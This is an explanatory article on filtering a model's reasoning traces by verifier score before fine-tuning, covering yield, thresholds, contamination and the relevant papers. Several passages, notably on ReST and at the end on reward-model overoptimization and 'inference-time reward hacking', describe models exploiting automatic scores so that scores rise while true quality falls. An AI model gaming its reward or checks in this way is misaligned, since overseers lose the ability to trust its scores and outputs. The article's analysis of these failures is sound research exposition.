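# Filtering a model's reasoning traces by verifier score before fine-tuning: yield, thresholds and the risk of training on unverified reasoning

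## How does a model's own reasoning become training data?

Large language models can write out intermediate steps before answering, and developers can turn those steps into training data. They have a model attempt a set of problems many times, score every attempt automatically, discard those that score too low, and fine-tune a model (train it further) on the rest. This procedure is usually called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the name to computational statistics, where a distribution that is too complex to sample directly is approached by sampling from a simpler one and rejecting the draws that fail a test. Here the simple distribution is the model's ordinary output and the complex one is good reasoning.

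The procedure is attractive because human experts are slow to write worked solutions and must be paid for them. Its weakness is that many filters check only the answer, but the model is then trained on the reasoning as well.

### One problem, four attempts

Take a schoolbook problem. Pencils come in boxes of 12; Maya buys 5 boxes and gives away 17 pencils; how many are left? The answer is 43. A *trace* is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, together with that answer. A *rollout* is one sampled attempt, and so one candidate trace. Models write in tokens (words or pieces of words) and draw each token at random from a set of probabilities, which is why repeated attempts differ. Suppose a model produces K = 4 rollouts:

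| Trace | Reasoning | Answer | Are the steps right? | Answer match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × 12 = 60; 60 − 17 = 43 | 43 | yes | 1 |
| B | 17 is one box and 5 more; 4 boxes hold 48; 48 − 5 = 43 | 43 | yes | 1 |
| C | 5 × 12 = 60; 60 + 17 = 77 | 77 | no | 0 |
| D | 5 × 12 = 50; 50 − 17 = 43 | 43 | no, two slips cancel | 1 |

A *verifier* is any automatic procedure that scores a trace. The verifier in the last column compares the final answer with an answer key. The *threshold* is the minimum score a trace needs for the filter to keep it, so a threshold of 1 keeps A, B and D. The *yield* is the share of candidates kept. Here it is three in four if we count rollouts, or one in one if we count problems and treat a problem as kept when at least one of its traces is.

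A trace is *sound* if its steps are correct and support its answer. Both sound traces passed, so the *true-pass rate* is 100%. One of the two unsound traces passed, so the *false-pass rate* is 50%. One of the three kept traces is unsound, so the *contamination* of the training set is 33%. Some papers call contamination the "false positive rate", a term that elsewhere means the false-pass rate.

Developers then fine-tune on the remaining traces, each paired with its problem. They can stop there or have the updated model attempt the problems again. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), which concerns agents that speak while they reason, uses repeated rounds. In each round, the current model produces four traces per scenario, and training continues on those that pass every automatic check. If scores are finer than pass or fail, developers can also rank the traces. Choosing the best trace for each problem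 can give a different set from choosing the best traces overall. In Lambert's worked example with five prompts, choosing the best overall selects two responses to one prompt and none to another.

### What each verifier can detect

An answer match is an *outcome check*. It tests only the result, so it cannot tell D from A. It is weakest where guessing is easy. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *STaR* that on five-option multiple-choice questions a model will be right about 20% of the time whatever the quality of its reasoning. The check can also reject good traces if the matching rule fails to parse the format of a correct answer.

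Recomputing the arithmetic as well takes little compute. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, ran the equations in each trace through Python and dropped traces with a wrong calculation. This check would catch D, but it would miss a trace whose equations are all true if there was no good reason to write them.

For code, unit tests take the place of the answer key. These are small programs that run the submitted code and check how it behaves. In *Marathoner*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) test both the new feature and whether existing features still work, and give credit only if every test passes. Tests do not check the written reasoning, and they miss any fault that nobody wrote a test for.

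Many tasks have no answer key. An *outcome reward model*, which is trained to give a whole response one score, needs no key at the time of filtering. It takes the reasoning as input, but its score is only an estimate and does not show where an error lies. Automatic scores can also stop tracking quality when a model is trained to maximize them. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, noticed that reinforcement learning quickly exploited two common translation metrics, so that scores rose while the translations got worse.

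A *process check* looks at the steps, usually with a process reward model that scores them one at a time. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) defines a step's score as the model's probability that the step contains no error, given the problem and everything written up to that point. Such a model may flag "5 × 12 = 50" in D, but it is less likely to detect that a correct step leads nowhere, because the later steps are not yet in its input.

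The most flexible verifier is a general language model that acts as a judge under written instructions. *ScalePRM* (2025) uses such a model to assess each step of a solution without access to the reference answer. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which documents a family of Japanese models, gpt-oss-120b rates responses from one to five on accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality. The same model wrote the traces, so whatever caused an error in a trace may well also keep the judge from catching it.

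How far a judge can be trusted depends partly on the domain. In *Zephyrus-R1*, Yu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had three meteorologists label 100 claims from weather reports as supported, refuted or neutral. Their training judge matched the experts' majority label on 63% of claims, while pairs of experts agreed with each other on only 46% to 57%. These claims came from finished reports, not reasoning steps, but the same difficulty probably arises in any field where experts disagree about what counts as correct.

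Developers often combine verifiers. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a filter for Tencent's robotics model that keeps a rollout only if its answer reaches a task-specific threshold and a language-model critic rates its reasoning as coherent and grounded in the image. The filter also favours problems on which the surviving rollouts agree, as some protection against lucky guesses.

### From step scores to one score

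A process reward model scores each step of a trace, so the scores must be combined into one number before a threshold can be applied. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The average is 0.73, the minimum is 0.2 and the product is about 0.15. With a threshold of 0.5, the average lets the trace through, and the other two rules reject it. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *B-STAR*, use the minimum. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification* uses the product, which also penalises longer traces. Ten steps that each score 0.95 have a product of 0.60, and twenty have a product of 0.36.

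The step score and the outcome check then have to be combined. Zeng and colleagues add one point for a matching answer to the minimum step score and apply the threshold to the sum, so a high score on one part can make up for a low score on the other. A gate, in which the outcome verdict limits the range of the score, prevents this. In *PRISM* (2026), a verifier marks each step as correct, neutral or incorrect, averages the marks, and also gives a verdict on the final answer. If the verdict is "incorrect", the trace scores below 0.3 however clean its steps; if "correct", it scores at least 0.5 and rises with the step average. *PRISM* uses this score to choose among answers, not to select fine-tuning data, but it would also work as a filter. Any threshold between 0.3 and 0.5 would reduce it to an outcome check, and the steps would begin to count only above 0.5.

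### What training does with a kept trace

Fine-tuning on the survivors is imitation. With $N$ kept traces, where $x_i$ is the problem and $y_{i,t}$ is token number $t$ of trace $i$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t}).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to a token given the problem and the preceding text. The formula doesn't include the verifier's score, so a trace that barely passed the threshold has the same weight per token as one that passed easily. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *LightReasoner* that the method treats trivial and crucial steps as equally valuable. The method also treats right and wrong steps as equally valuable.

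The effect on one token is easy to work out. A model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. Differentiating the loss shows that a training step pushes up the raw score of the token in the trace, by an amount proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is its current probability, and pushes down every alternative. In trace D the token after "5 × 12 =" is 50. If the model had given 50 a probability of 0.05, the push is 0.95. Trace A has 60 in the same place, and if 60 had a probability of 0.9 its push is only 0.1. So, occurrence for occurrence, the wrong token gets the stronger push, because it was the more surprising one. (Tokens share parameters, so an update for one can disturb another. The claim concerns the direction in which each term pushes.)

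Reinforcement learning starts from a different goal, which is to raise the expected reward $r(x,y)$ of whatever the model writes. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient of that goal, known as the policy gradient, is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

Let $r$ be 1 for a trace that passes the filter and 0 for one that fails. Failed traces drop out, and each passing trace contributes the gradient of its log-probability, which is a sum over its tokens. The result is the imitation gradient multiplied by the yield per rollout, with its sign reversed because training maximizes reward but minimizes imitation loss. Zelikman and colleagues made this connection in 2022. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reaches the same form by simplifying GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning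 method for reasoning models.

Fine-tuning on filtered traces matches reinforcement learning only when the samples are fresh. After the first update, the stored traces come from a slightly older model. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) names this as the main difference between its method, which samples once per round, and standard reinforcement learning, which keeps sampling from the latest model. The two can also treat failures differently. GRPO compares each rollout with others on the same problem, so a failed attempt makes the model less likely to write the same thing again. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) describes the result as weighted supervised learning on passes and failures together. A filter discards the failures, which *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) credits with keeping training stable because the objective then has an upper bound.

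The link to reinforcement learning also shows why trace D has limited influence on average. Averaged over everything the model might write at a given point, the net push on token $k$ is $p_k(q_k-\bar q)$, where $q_k$ is the chance that a trace passes after writing $k$ there and $\bar q$ is the average chance over all tokens. Writing 50 usually leads to a wrong answer, so its probability falls on average, even though D alone raises it. The filter does little to discourage an unsound step that rarely makes the answer wrong, as on a yes-or-no question. If the filter keeps everything, every $q_k$ equals 1 and the net push is zero, so a model's first update on its own unfiltered samples changes nothing on average. This averaging argument is weaker when training makes repeated passes over a small stored set, because the model then fits the particular traces in the set, including D.

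### Who wrote the trace

All of that assumes *self-generated* traces, which come from the model that will train on them. *Teacher-generated* traces come from a different model, usually a stronger one. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the gradient for imitating fixed demonstrations, which averages over text from another source, with the policy gradient, which averages over the model's own text. Training on teacher traces raises a token's probability wherever the kept traces use it more often than the student does. Even unfiltered teacher traces therefore change the student, which can pick up the teacher's habits, good or bad.

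Papers use similar names for fine-tuning on a model's own traces and on a teacher's. Yuan and colleagues introduced rejection-sampling fine-tuning with self-generated traces, but *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) defines rejection fine-tuning as using responses written by a teacher such as GPT-4. Some cases fall in between. For *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*, Tencent's team retrained an earlier checkpoint on traces from a version of the model that had already been through reinforcement learning.

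A fine-tuned model's accuracy depends on which model wrote its training traces. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) reports fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on sets of 5,400 to 6,500 correct traces for Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The model then solved 55.2% of puzzles on the first attempt when trained on its own traces, 60.5% with traces from Llama-70B and 61.7% with traces from GPT-4o. It solved about 88% with traces from a copy of itself that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. That copy was closely related to the model being fine-tuned and presumably also much better at the puzzle, so the comparison does not separate the effect of similarity from that of skill.

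### From STaR to 2026

Zelikman and colleagues described the basic loop in 2022 and called it STaR, for "Self-Taught Reasoner". They prompted GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, with a few worked examples, kept the traces that reached the right answer, and fine-tuned the original model on them. They then repeated the process, using the fine-tuned model to generate the next traces. Problems the model never solved supplied no training signal, so they showed it the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and deleted the hint before training. Singh and colleagues later found that this method increases the number of traces that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, STaR reached 72.5%, against 60.0% for the same model trained to give answers directly. Zelikman and colleagues left open how to filter out bad reasoning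 on tasks where guessing often succeeds.

Two papers from August 2023 shaped later versions of the method. Yuan and colleagues sampled 100 traces per problem on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, checked the answers and calculations, and kept one trace for each distinct list of equations. For LLaMA-7B, this left about 5 of 53 correct traces per problem. Fine-tuning on the human-written solutions alone gave 35.9% accuracy. Adding the model's own traces raised it to 41.7%, and adding traces pooled from several models raised it to 49.3%. Gulcehre and colleagues' ReST used a learned reward model instead of an answer key. Its "Grow" step samples a large batch, and several "Improve" steps then fine-tune on smaller, higher-scoring subsets of that batch as the threshold rises. They tested ReST on translation rather than reasoning. That December, Singh and colleagues applied it to mathematics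 and code, using pass-or-fail scores.

The method is still in use, mostly as a stage before reinforcement learning. In *Zephyrus-R1*, Yu and colleagues apply it to a model's own traces as it answers weather questions by running code. The answer score counts only if the model accessed the data tool the question requires, which comparing answers alone would not check. They keep only full-credit traces, at most two per question, and prefer those with fewer errors, turns and tokens.

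In *Marathoner*, Zhang and colleagues fine-tune a model on reasoning traces from another model, Kimi K3, rather than on its own. They build programming tasks from real changes to GitHub projects, have Kimi K3 work on them, often for hours, and keep the traces that pass every test. They treat passing as assurance that these traces are correct, but the tests check only the final code, so the written reasoning before it enters the training set unchecked.

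## How much survives the filter?

In recent pipelines that publish figures, about 3% to 55% of rollouts pass the filter. These pipelines differ in their tasks, in what they require of a trace and sometimes in what they count, so a low yield doesn't necessarily mean a weak model. The 3% figure, for example, comes from a filter that checks much more than the answer.

### Three scores for one trace

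*Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Agentic Verifier for AI Agents* (Tan, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes Argos, a verifier for questions about images and videos. The team, mostly from Microsoft Research, uses Argos first to filter reasoning traces for fine-tuning and later to compute rewards for reinforcement learning. GLM-4.1V, a vision-language model with 9 billion parameters, generated most of the traces, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash generated a smaller number. The model fine-tuned on the filtered traces is Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

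The team wanted each reasoning trace to give image coordinates for the objects it mentions, such as a dog. The teacher model, GLM-4.1V, does not do this unprompted, but it reads text in images well, so the pipeline adds the coordinates to the image. GPT-4o lists the objects relevant to the question, Molmo-7B locates them, and the pipeline overlays the resulting points. The teacher then writes eight rollouts per sample (one question with its image or video).

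Argos scores each rollout on up to three things. The answer score is 1 or 0. Multiple-choice and short answers must match the key exactly, numbers may be off by up to 5%, and a language model checks whether a longer answer means the same as the reference.

The grounding score is the share of cited points that land on the right object. For each point, an object detector finds the named object and a second model traces its outline. The point counts as correct if it falls inside the outline. Object detectors struggle with charts and maps, so a pointing model replaces the detector for those images. For videos, a larger model, GLM-4.5V, also checks whether the frames show what the trace describes.

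A point can be placed correctly and still give little evidence for the answer. In one published training example, the question is whether any vehicle in a street scene has a visible spare tyre. The trace gives a single point, labelled "jeep or utility vehicle". Argos can confirm that the point lies on a jeep, but this doesn't show whether the jeep has a visible spare tyre.

Tan and colleagues call the last score reasoning quality. A larger model is given the question, the image and the reasoning, and the score is the probability it then assigns to the trace's answer. This measures whether the answer follows from the reasoning, even if the reasoning is wrong, so "consistency" is a more accurate name. Trace D in the pencil problem ended with "50 − 17 = 43", so the model would probably give 43 a high probability, although both of the trace's calculations are wrong. On an easy question, the model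 may also be able to get the answer from the question and image alone, regardless of the reasoning.

Argos combines the scores with a gated average. Let $A$, $G$ and $C$ be the answer, grounding and consistency scores, $w_A$, $w_G$ and $w_C$ their weights, and $\tau$ the gate:

$$R=\begin{cases}A & \text{if } A<\tau\\[4pt] \dfrac{w_A A+w_G G+w_C C}{w_A+w_G+w_C} & \text{if } A\ge\tau\end{cases}$$

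Since $A$ is always 0 or 1, any gate threshold greater than 0 and at most 1 has the same effect. A wrong answer scores 0 however good its pointing, and the average is computed only for right answers.

### What does a threshold of 0.7 let through?

The filter drops a sample if the best of its eight rollouts scores below 0.7, which leaves about 85,000 samples. Tan and colleagues say they also require a correct answer, but the threshold already ensures this. The filter can still discard a correct response. In an example with a picture of bears, it does so because the response's points are badly placed.

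How badly placed they may be depends on the weights, and Tan and colleagues do not say which weights the filter used. Suppose the answer and grounding scores each had a weight of 1 and consistency a weight of 0.1. A trace with a correct answer would then pass when

$$\frac{1+G+0.1\,C}{2.1}\ge 0.7,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad G+0.1\,C\ge 0.47.$$

With perfect consistency, 37% of the points must be right. With none at all, 47% must be. A threshold of 0.7 sounds demanding, but the correct answer alone supplies 0.48 of it. Equal weights would produce a different filter:

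| Points on target | Consistency | Score with weights 1, 1, 0.1 | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 1.0 | 0.76, passes | 0.83, passes |
| 3 of 8 | 1.0 | 0.70, passes | 0.79, passes |
| 1 of 3 | 1.0 | 0.68, fails | 0.78, passes |
| 2 of 5 | 0.5 | 0.69, fails | 0.63, fails |
| all | 0.0 | 0.95, passes | 0.67, fails |

(All five traces have the correct answer. The scores are calculations from the formula, not results from the paper.)

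With equal weights, a fully consistent trace could pass with only one in ten of its points on target. If the weights were 1, 1 and 0.1, a trace could pass with every point on target even if its reasoning did not support its answer at all. The threshold therefore means little to an outside reader who doesn't know the weights, and neither set of weights requires most of the cited evidence to be correct.

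Some faults escape all three scores. In one published training trace, the teacher correctly identifies the highlighted continent on a world map as Antarctica and cites "the second image (with coordinate overlays)" as confirmation. The teacher had that image, but the team left the overlaid images out of fine-tuning, so the trace trains the student to cite a picture it never received. A check on the trace alone would be unlikely to catch this, since the reasoning was reasonable for the teacher.

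### What does 3.1% count?

Tan and colleagues report a yield of about 3.1%. In the main text, they give this figure as an example of how often good models produce unreliable rollouts. In the appendix, they write that only about 3.1% of rollouts were usable and that they used Argos to deal with this. The appendix wording suggests that they had some measure of usability before the filter ran, but the main text could equally be describing the filter's own output.

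They also do not break the failures down by test. This matters because the grounding test may have been easy to pass, and the teacher could read coordinates straight off the image. If the teacher answered 60% of the questions correctly, a yield of 3.1% would mean that only about one in nineteen correct traces passed the other tests. Perhaps Molmo-7B often marked the wrong objects, or the teacher often left out coordinates or wrote them in a form that the software could not parse. Each problem would need a different fix, and the overall yield cannot distinguish between them.

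The unit matters too. If 3.1% of rollouts are usable and every rollout is an independent draw with the same chance of success, the share of samples with at least one usable rollout among eight is

$$1-(1-0.031)^8\approx 0.22.$$

So a yield of 3.1% per rollout would become 22% per sample. But the chance of success varies between samples, because some questions are harder than others and, in Argos, all eight rollouts for a sample share one set of overlaid points. If Molmo-7B marks the wrong object, that error can spoil all eight attempts.

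Let $p$ be the chance that a rollout succeeds on a given sample. The per-sample yield with $K$ rollouts is the average of $1-(1-p)^K$ over samples. This curve flattens as $p$ rises, so for the same average $p$, more variation between samples means a lower per-sample yield. Suppose $K=8$, and one sample in ten has a 31% success rate while the rest have none. The yield per rollout is still 3.1%, but only 9.5% of samples have a usable trace. If each sample's rollouts all succeed or all fail, the per-sample yield drops to 3.1%, the same as the yield per rollout. It can't exceed 24.8%, which it reaches only if no sample has more than one usable rollout.

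These limits allow a rough check on the published numbers. Tan and colleagues took their reinforcement-learning data from Video-R1-260K, which has about 260,000 samples, and they say their fine-tuning data came from a separate part of the same dataset. Eight rollouts for each of 260,000 samples would make 2.08 million rollouts, and 3.1% of those is about 64,000, too few to supply 85,000 samples. Either the starting pool was larger, the Gemini traces made up the difference, or the final filter kept a different share of rollouts than 3.1%. The paper doesn't include enough detail to tell which.

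### Grounding after fine-tuning

The team then tested whether the pointing would last. Starting from the model fine-tuned on the filtered traces, they trained two versions with reinforcement learning on a small set of counting questions, one with the Argos reward and the other with a reward for correct answers only. They tested both on 1,500 samples from a different dataset.

A chart in Microsoft's blog post *Argos* compares two versions of a model over 15 training steps, one trained with an answer-only reward and the other with the Argos reward. Both began with a grounding accuracy of about 0.39. With the answer-only reward, grounding accuracy rose slightly and then fell to about 0.1, while answer accuracy fell from about 0.54 to 0.50. With the Argos reward, grounding accuracy rose to just above 0.5. Answer accuracy in that version rose a little and then stayed roughly flat, although Microsoft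 describes it as improving steadily.

The fall to 0.1 fits the earlier account of what an outcome check can teach. If a misplaced point rarely makes the answer wrong, rewarding correct answers does almost nothing to train the model to place points correctly, and it can lose what it learned in fine-tuning. However, the experiment is small, and the grounding measure is presumably close to what the Argos version was trained to maximise. That would exaggerate the rise to 0.5 more than it would explain the fall.

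Tan and colleagues conclude that curated fine-tuning data is not sufficient to keep a model grounded. Their results support this for answer-only reinforcement learning, but do not show how much the filter itself contributed. Measuring that would require a comparison model fine-tuned on the same number of unfiltered traces, which the paper does not include. Its ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time) all start from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and vary only the later reward.

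### Yields in other pipelines

Filters that check only the final answer usually keep far more. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B write 16 traces for each of 3,000 competition-style mathematics problems from DAPO-Math-17K. A program that compares mathematical answers passed 22,222 of the 48,000 traces. Models trained on only the passing traces and models trained on only the failing ones had surprisingly similar accuracy.

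Yu, Fisher and colleagues sampled eight rollouts per question for both sizes of the weather agent in *Zephyrus-R1*. With 710 questions in the pool, that makes 5,680 rollouts for each model, which matches both percentages they report.

| Pipeline | Who wrote the traces | What had to pass | Candidates | Passed | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argos, Tan and colleagues | teacher, mainly GLM-4.1V 9B | answer, plus a combined score of 0.7 | not stated | about 85,000 samples | about 3.1% of rollouts, stage unclear |
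| Competition mathematics, Yu, Liang and colleagues | teacher, Qwen3-4B | answer | 48,000 rollouts | 22,222 | 46.3% of rollouts |
| *Zephyrus-R1*, Yu, Fisher and colleagues | self, Qwen3.5-4B | full-credit answer and required tool | 5,680 rollouts | 1,801 | 31.7% of rollouts |
| *Zephyrus-R1*, larger model | self, Qwen3.8-27B | same | 5,680 rollouts | 3,125 | 55.0% of rollouts |
| Grade-school problems, Yuan and colleagues (2023) | self, LLaMA-7B | answer and calculations | 100 rollouts per problem | about 53 per problem | about 53% of rollouts, or 5% after removing repeats |
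| Mastered problems, Yu, Liang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | at least 7 of 8 attempts correct | about 17,000 problems | 444 | about 2.6% of problems |
| Mastered problems, larger model | Qwen3-14B-Base | same | about 17,000 problems | 643 | about 3.8% of problems |

The last two rows show that a percentage alone can mislead. Their yields look similar to that of Argos, but they count problems, and a problem was kept only if the model solved it almost every time. Yu, Liang and colleagues wanted problems that each model had already mastered, so that later training would add little new knowledge. Keeping every problem with at least one correct attempt in eight would have raised the yields, probably by a lot.

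Yield also determines how much compute each passing trace requires. A pipeline generates about two rollouts for each one that passes at a yield of 46.3%, and about 32 at 3.1%. False passes are a greater worry at the lower yield because sound traces may be scarce among the candidates.

### Why do yields differ so much?

*Zephyrus-R1* provides the clearest evidence on how model strength affects yield. With the same questions, number of attempts and main tests, moving from a 4-billion-parameter model to a 27-billion-parameter model raised the yield from 31.7% to 55.0%.

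Yield can depend as much on whether the teacher or the student writes the traces as on model size. Yu, Liang and colleagues report their students' accuracy on the training problems after fine-tuning and how much it had improved. Subtracting the improvement from the final accuracy gives starting accuracies of about 13% for Qwen3-4B-Base and 7% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The teacher, Qwen3-4B, is a further-trained relative of Qwen3-4B-Base, and 46% of its attempts passed the filter. If the students had written their own traces, the same filter would probably have kept a third as many or fewer, though this ratio is approximate because sampling settings may have differed. A self-generated set is therefore smallest when the model is weakest, unless the developers sample more attempts.

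Difficulty varies even within one kind of task. On held-out weather questions, the untrained 4B model in *Zephyrus-R1* averaged 0.33 on numerical questions and 0.52 on questions asking which regions were unusually warm, wet or otherwise anomalous. These scores include partial credit and are not yields, but a filter on the same answers would probably keep a different share of each type. A pipeline's overall yield therefore depends partly on the mix of questions its developers chose.

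Adding a test can only lower the yield, but the number of tests is a poor guide to how far. For two tests,

$$\text{yield}=P(\text{first passes})\times P(\text{second passes}\mid\text{first passes}).$$

The data-tool requirement in Yu, Fisher and colleagues' filter removes almost no traces, because the untrained models already used the right tool in over 99% of rollouts. Requiring full credit probably removes more. A numerical answer within 1% of the reference earns full credit and one within 5% earns half, so the filter discards near misses that an average score would partly count. In Argos, by contrast, the tests of more than the final answer may account for most of the discarded traces, if the teacher was reasonably accurate.

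Sampling more attempts per problem raises the share of problems with at least one passing trace but does not change the expected yield per rollout. Yu, Liang and colleagues built several training sets from a fixed budget of about 64,000 rollouts, ranging from 500 problems with 128 attempts each to 16,000 problems with four each. A problem that the teacher solves one time in ten has a 34% chance of entering the training set with four attempts and is almost certain to enter with 128. The two designs should yield a similar number of correct traces, but the 16,000-problem design will lose many of its hard problems, and the 500-problem design will keep many solutions to each easy problem.

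Some developers also cap the number of traces per problem, which lowers the yield further. Yu, Fisher and colleagues keep at most two per question, so neither of their training sets can exceed 1,420 traces, or 25% of the rollouts. For the 27B model, that cap discards more than half of the 3,125 traces that passed. The 4B model's set was probably smaller still, since any question with fewer than two passing traces falls short of the cap. It contained at least roughly 725 traces, because the selected checkpoint came at step 546 of a run that made three passes through the data, four traces at a time. So although 31.7% of the 4B model's rollouts passed, the model trained on somewhere between 13% and 25% of all rollouts.

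## How does the threshold trade quantity against reliability?

Yield counts every trace that passes, sound or not, and three numbers are enough to separate the two groups. Let $\pi$ be the share of candidates that are sound (a plain number here, not the model $\pi_\theta$), $a$ the true-pass rate and $b$ the false-pass rate. Sound traces that pass make up $\pi a$ of all candidates, and unsound traces that pass make up $(1-\pi)b$. So

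$$\text{yield}=\pi a+(1-\pi)b,\qquad \text{sound share of kept traces}=\frac{\pi a}{\pi a+(1-\pi)b}.$$

Contamination is one minus the sound share. With $a$ at 90%, the results depend heavily on the pool:

| Sound share of candidates | False-pass rate | Yield per rollout | Sound share of kept traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 47.5% | 95% |
| 10% | 5% | 13.5% | 67% |
| 3% | 5% | 7.6% | 36% |
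| 3% | 0.3% | 3.0% | 90% |

The first three rows use the same filter, which is 18 times as likely to pass a sound trace as an unsound one and so multiplies the ratio of sound to unsound traces by 18. A pool that is half sound goes from 1:1 to 18:1, but one that is 3% sound goes from about 1:32 to 18:32, which leaves most of the training set unsound. Making that set 90% sound would require a false-pass rate near 0.3%. Passing more of the sound traces would barely help, since even a true-pass rate of 100% raises the sound share only from 36% to 38%.

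A low yield therefore does not by itself show that the kept traces are sound. Suppose two filters both keep 3.1% of rollouts, the figure given for Argos, and both pass 90% of sound traces. If 3.1% of the first filter's candidates are sound and it passes 0.3% of unsound traces, about 91% of the traces it keeps are sound. If only 0.1% of the second filter's candidates are sound and it passes 3% of unsound traces, its yield is the same, but only about 3% of the traces it keeps are sound.

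The false-pass rate $b$ and the yield give an upper bound on contamination even when $\pi$ is unknown. Unsound traces that pass make up at most a share $b$ of all candidates, so contamination is at most $b$ divided by the yield. At a yield of 46.3%, a false-pass rate of 5% keeps contamination below 11%. At a yield of 3.1%, a similar bound requires a false-pass rate of about 0.3%.

### Sampling until something passes

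Suppose the model cannot solve a problem, so none of its traces is sound. If each of $K$ rollouts has an independent chance $b$ of passing the filter, the probability that at least one passes is $1-(1-b)^K$. When $b$ is 5%, that probability is 34% for eight rollouts and 96% for 64. Extra rollouts add hard problems to the training set, but also problems that the model cannot solve at all.

The effect of more rollouts on contamination depends on how many traces the developers keep per problem. If they keep every trace that passes, the numbers of sound and unsound traces grow in proportion, and expected contamination stays the same. If they keep one trace per problem, contamination rises. Suppose the model writes a sound trace half the time on half of the problems, and never on the rest. With the same filter and one passing trace per problem, contamination is 14% after one rollout, 29% after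 eight and 52% after 64. Once the solvable problems have their trace, further rollouts add only unsound traces from the unsolvable ones. Looser caps on traces per problem, like the limit of two in *Zephyrus-R1*, also make contamination rise with more rollouts.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on two sets of Python programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, which each have an original set of unit tests and a much larger extended set. They used the original tests as the filter and counted a solution as wrong if it passed them but failed the extended ones. For example, one task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also converted each number to an integer, but it passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

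Weaker models had more wrong solutions among those that passed. Most of the difference came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so a single false-pass rate for a whole dataset can hide large differences between problems. Attempts on the same problem are also not really independent, because one gap in the tests may let many wrong attempts pass.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that false passes became more common at later attempts. Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval explains why. It treats 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of a correct solution per attempt, and the rest as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests pass every correct solution and 25% of wrong ones. These numbers imply that 16% of the solutions accepted on the first attempt are wrong, rising to 42% on the second and 58% on the third, because most of the easy tasks already have an accepted solution by then.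 If sampling continued until every task had a passing solution, 28% of the accepted solutions would be wrong.

The increase was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and much gentler for the Code Llama models, a difference the team could not explain. They suspect that weak models with imperfect verifiers cannot produce training sets good enough for competitive reasoning models, but they did not train any models to test this.

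### What does raising the threshold change?

When a verifier gives graded scores, $a$ and $b$ both depend on the threshold. Raising the threshold never increases either, because a trace that failed before still fails. The kept set becomes more reliable only if $b$ falls by a larger proportion than $a$. For a small increase in the threshold, this happens when the traces removed are less likely to be sound than those that remain.

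Suppose that 3% of candidate traces are sound. Verifier scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 2 for sound traces and 0 for unsound ones. The last column also assumes that one in 200 unsound traces has some feature that causes the verifier to give it the highest score.

| Threshold | True-pass rate | False-pass rate | Yield | Sound share | Sound share if 1 in 200 unsound traces fools the verifier |
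|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 17.9% | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 3.7% | 40% | 36% |
| 3 | 16% | 0.13% | 0.61% | 78% | 44% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.003% | 0.07% | 96% | 12% |

With the well-behaved verifier, a stricter threshold always makes the kept traces more reliable, but raising the share of sound traces from 40% to 96% discards more than 95% of the sound traces that the lower threshold kept. A developer would need to generate about 50 times as many rollouts to get a training set of the same size.

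With the flawed verifier, the share of kept traces that are sound peaks at a threshold of around 3 and then falls sharply. The unsound traces that the verifier scores highly are too rare to matter at a low threshold, but a high threshold removes nearly everything else, so they make up most of what is left. The average score of the kept traces keeps rising as the threshold goes up, so the decline doesn't show in the verifier's scores.

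### When do the highest scores stop tracking quality?

Researchers have studied this trade-off mostly through best-of-N selection, which samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Choosing the best of 64 is roughly as selective as a threshold that passes 1.6% of responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) ran a controlled test with a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. As selection on the scores of another, imperfect reward model became stricter, the gold score rose at first but eventually fell.

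Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually someone who has overestimated the item's value. With more candidates, the winner is more likely to have been chosen because of an error in its score. They prove that, as N grows, expected true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. This allows four patterns: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, or immediate decline. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but by their own account the fall happens in only some of these cases.

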